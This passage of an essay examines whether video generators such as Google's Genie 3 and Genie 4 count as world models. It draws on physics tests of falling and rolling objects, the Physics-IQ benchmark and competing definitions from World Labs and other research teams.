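To see what would happen if gravity were halved, the user of a gravity simulator changes one number, while a Genie user has to type the request. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that typed changes, such as new weather or an extra character, increase the range of "what if" scenarios, and NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes them as a way to model counterfactuals. A falling ball would be a good test. Dropped from 1.25 metres, it should land after about 0.50 seconds, or 12 frames. Under half the gravity, it should take about 0.71 seconds, or 17 frames. A ball that took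 25 frames might look just as convincing, so the user would have to count frames to check the result.

Genie 4 also works with Google's Gemini models, which makes it harder to tell which model produced an answer. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes a Gemini model that monitors the scene, breaks a task into steps and checks whether each one has succeeded. In a robotics experiment, another Gemini model wrote a plan and sent the steps to Genie 4 as captions while it generated the video. According to Mynavi News, the demonstration showed Apollo, a humanoid robot, playing checkers.

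If Genie's caption describes the robot picking up a piece, a video of the robot doing so is poor evidence that a real robot could. The outcome came from the caption, much as the chess moves came from the labels on Aaronson's waterfall. The video would be better evidence if the caption described only the commands sent to the robot's motors, so that Genie had to predict whether the fingers closed on the piece.

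### Rules, or the nearest example?

Whether a video generator could handle half gravity depends on whether it has learned a rule for how things fall or imitates similar clips. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this with simple computer-generated clips in which balls rolled at a constant speed, collided or followed an arc. They trained networks on up to 3 million clips, then had them continue new clips from the first few frames. A ball at constant speed follows a very simple rule, moving the same distance in every frame.

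The networks were accurate when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training clips, and bigger networks with more data did better. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large, and using bigger networks and more data hardly helped.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the networks did poorly outside the training range because they had learned a slightly wrong rule. The researchers trained one network on fast balls that all moved right, and a second on fast balls that moved in both directions. They then showed each network a slow ball moving right. The first network tended to speed the ball up, while the second sometimes made it turn round and go left. A slightly wrong rule for motion wouldn't reverse the ball, but matching it to the nearest training clip might.

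Kang and colleagues also trained a network on balls of one colour and squares of another. When they showed it a square in the balls' colour, it turned the square into a ball. They concluded from several such tests that the networks matched clips by colour first, then by size, speed and shape, in that order.

The networks did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In clips where several objects fell and hit one another, people judged 67 per cent of the generated videos physically abnormal when the training clips had covered 6 combinations of objects, but only 10 per cent when they had covered 60. So imitation can produce plausible motion in most new combinations if the examples are varied enough. These were also small networks trained only on simple shapes, and a generator trained on a large share of the internet's video might have learned more general rules.

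Saman Motamed and colleagues tested such generators in 2025 with the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed 66 real scenes twice each, because two takes of the same event never match exactly. A generator would score 100 if its continuation came as close to the real film as the second take did. The best generator tested scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Later that year, the company Sand AI reported a score of 56 for its Magi-1, so the early scores aren't necessarily a limit.

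*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) examines gravity in generated videos. Objects seem to fall too slowly, but the scale is unknown, so they may be falling from a greater height than it appears. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing two falls in the same video. An object takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall a height h under gravity g, so one that starts four times as high should take twice as long, whatever the scale or the strength of gravity. The falls in the generated videos did not follow this ratio.

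That is a more serious failure than having the wrong value of g, because if no single value fits the way a network makes things fall, the user has no value to halve. Extra training on only 100 clips of a single falling ball raised one generator's effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 metres per second squared, still about a third below the real value of 9.81. None of these experiments tested Genie, and newer generators may do better.

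### What should the name require?

World Labs sorts world models by whether they output pictures (renderers), state (simulators) or actions (planners). It has a stake in this division, because it classes Genie 3 as a renderer and presents its own Marble as a first move towards simulators, which it considers the most consequential kind. Still, the division can be used to predict which questions about the wall are easy to answer. A user can see what is on the left in a renderer's picture but has to work out a distance, which a program can look up in a simulator's state. Planners fit less well, because "turn left" is an instruction rather than an answer about the room. Under Minsky's definition, a planner normally uses a model rather than being one, though it can serve as one if somebody studies its choices, as Richens and colleagues did.

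World Labs also uses "simulator" more loosely than the gravity program would suggest. It counts any system that outputs a faithful state that people and programs can compute on, whether or not the reader can change the laws behind it, so Huygens's orrery nearly qualifies.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, objects that this division classifies outputs without defining the internal model that produces them. One system may produce all three kinds of output. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can generate video, predict the results of actions or propose actions, depending on its setup. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with limited computing resources.

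This definition requires a rule for change, so it excludes maps, although maps answer many questions with little work. It does not limit how much work the reader must do, so the sheet of paper with Newton's law and the planets' starting positions would qualify, however long it took a person to find Mars with it. Later in the article, the team suggests reserving the name for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes, and make testable predictions. The last condition is an improvement because anyone who calls a scene generator a world model must then specify what its scenes should be checked against.

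The team also disagrees with Yann LeCun, who argues that predicting every pixel wastes a network's capacity on irrelevant detail, and that networks should predict compressed representations instead. The team agrees that perfect pixels shouldn't be the goal, but thinks that turning a representation back into a picture is a good way to see what it has lost. A network can plan without the picture, as MuZero does, but then a person can't check as easily whether it has put a wall in the wrong place.

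Bai, Lei and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *From Masks to Worlds*, where a "true world model" must generate what an observer would see, respond to actions in real time and have a lasting memory. MuZero doesn't qualify because it doesn't generate observations, and they place Genie 3 at a stage before lasting memory. Requiring memory makes sense for a world that people explore, because without it the question "Is the door I opened still open?" has no stable answer. But requiring observations would exclude a system that doesn't generate them, even if it could answer every question a chess player needs answered.

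Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define world models by what is inside a network. They point out that a network people call a world model because it predicts what comes next might not contain one. It might predict well in some other way, as their tic-tac-toe program does by looking up the sequence of moves.

In 2023 Yida Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg fitted linear probes to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on flat pictures with no depth information. The probes recovered roughly how far away each part of the scene was, and when the researchers changed this information inside the network, the finished picture changed to match.

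World Labs holds that renderers such as Genie 3 have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. A similar probe could test that claim. If it recovered the distance to the wall from Genie's activity, and if editing that distance moved the wall in later frames, then Genie would be using a model of the room that its users can't consult directly without the probe.
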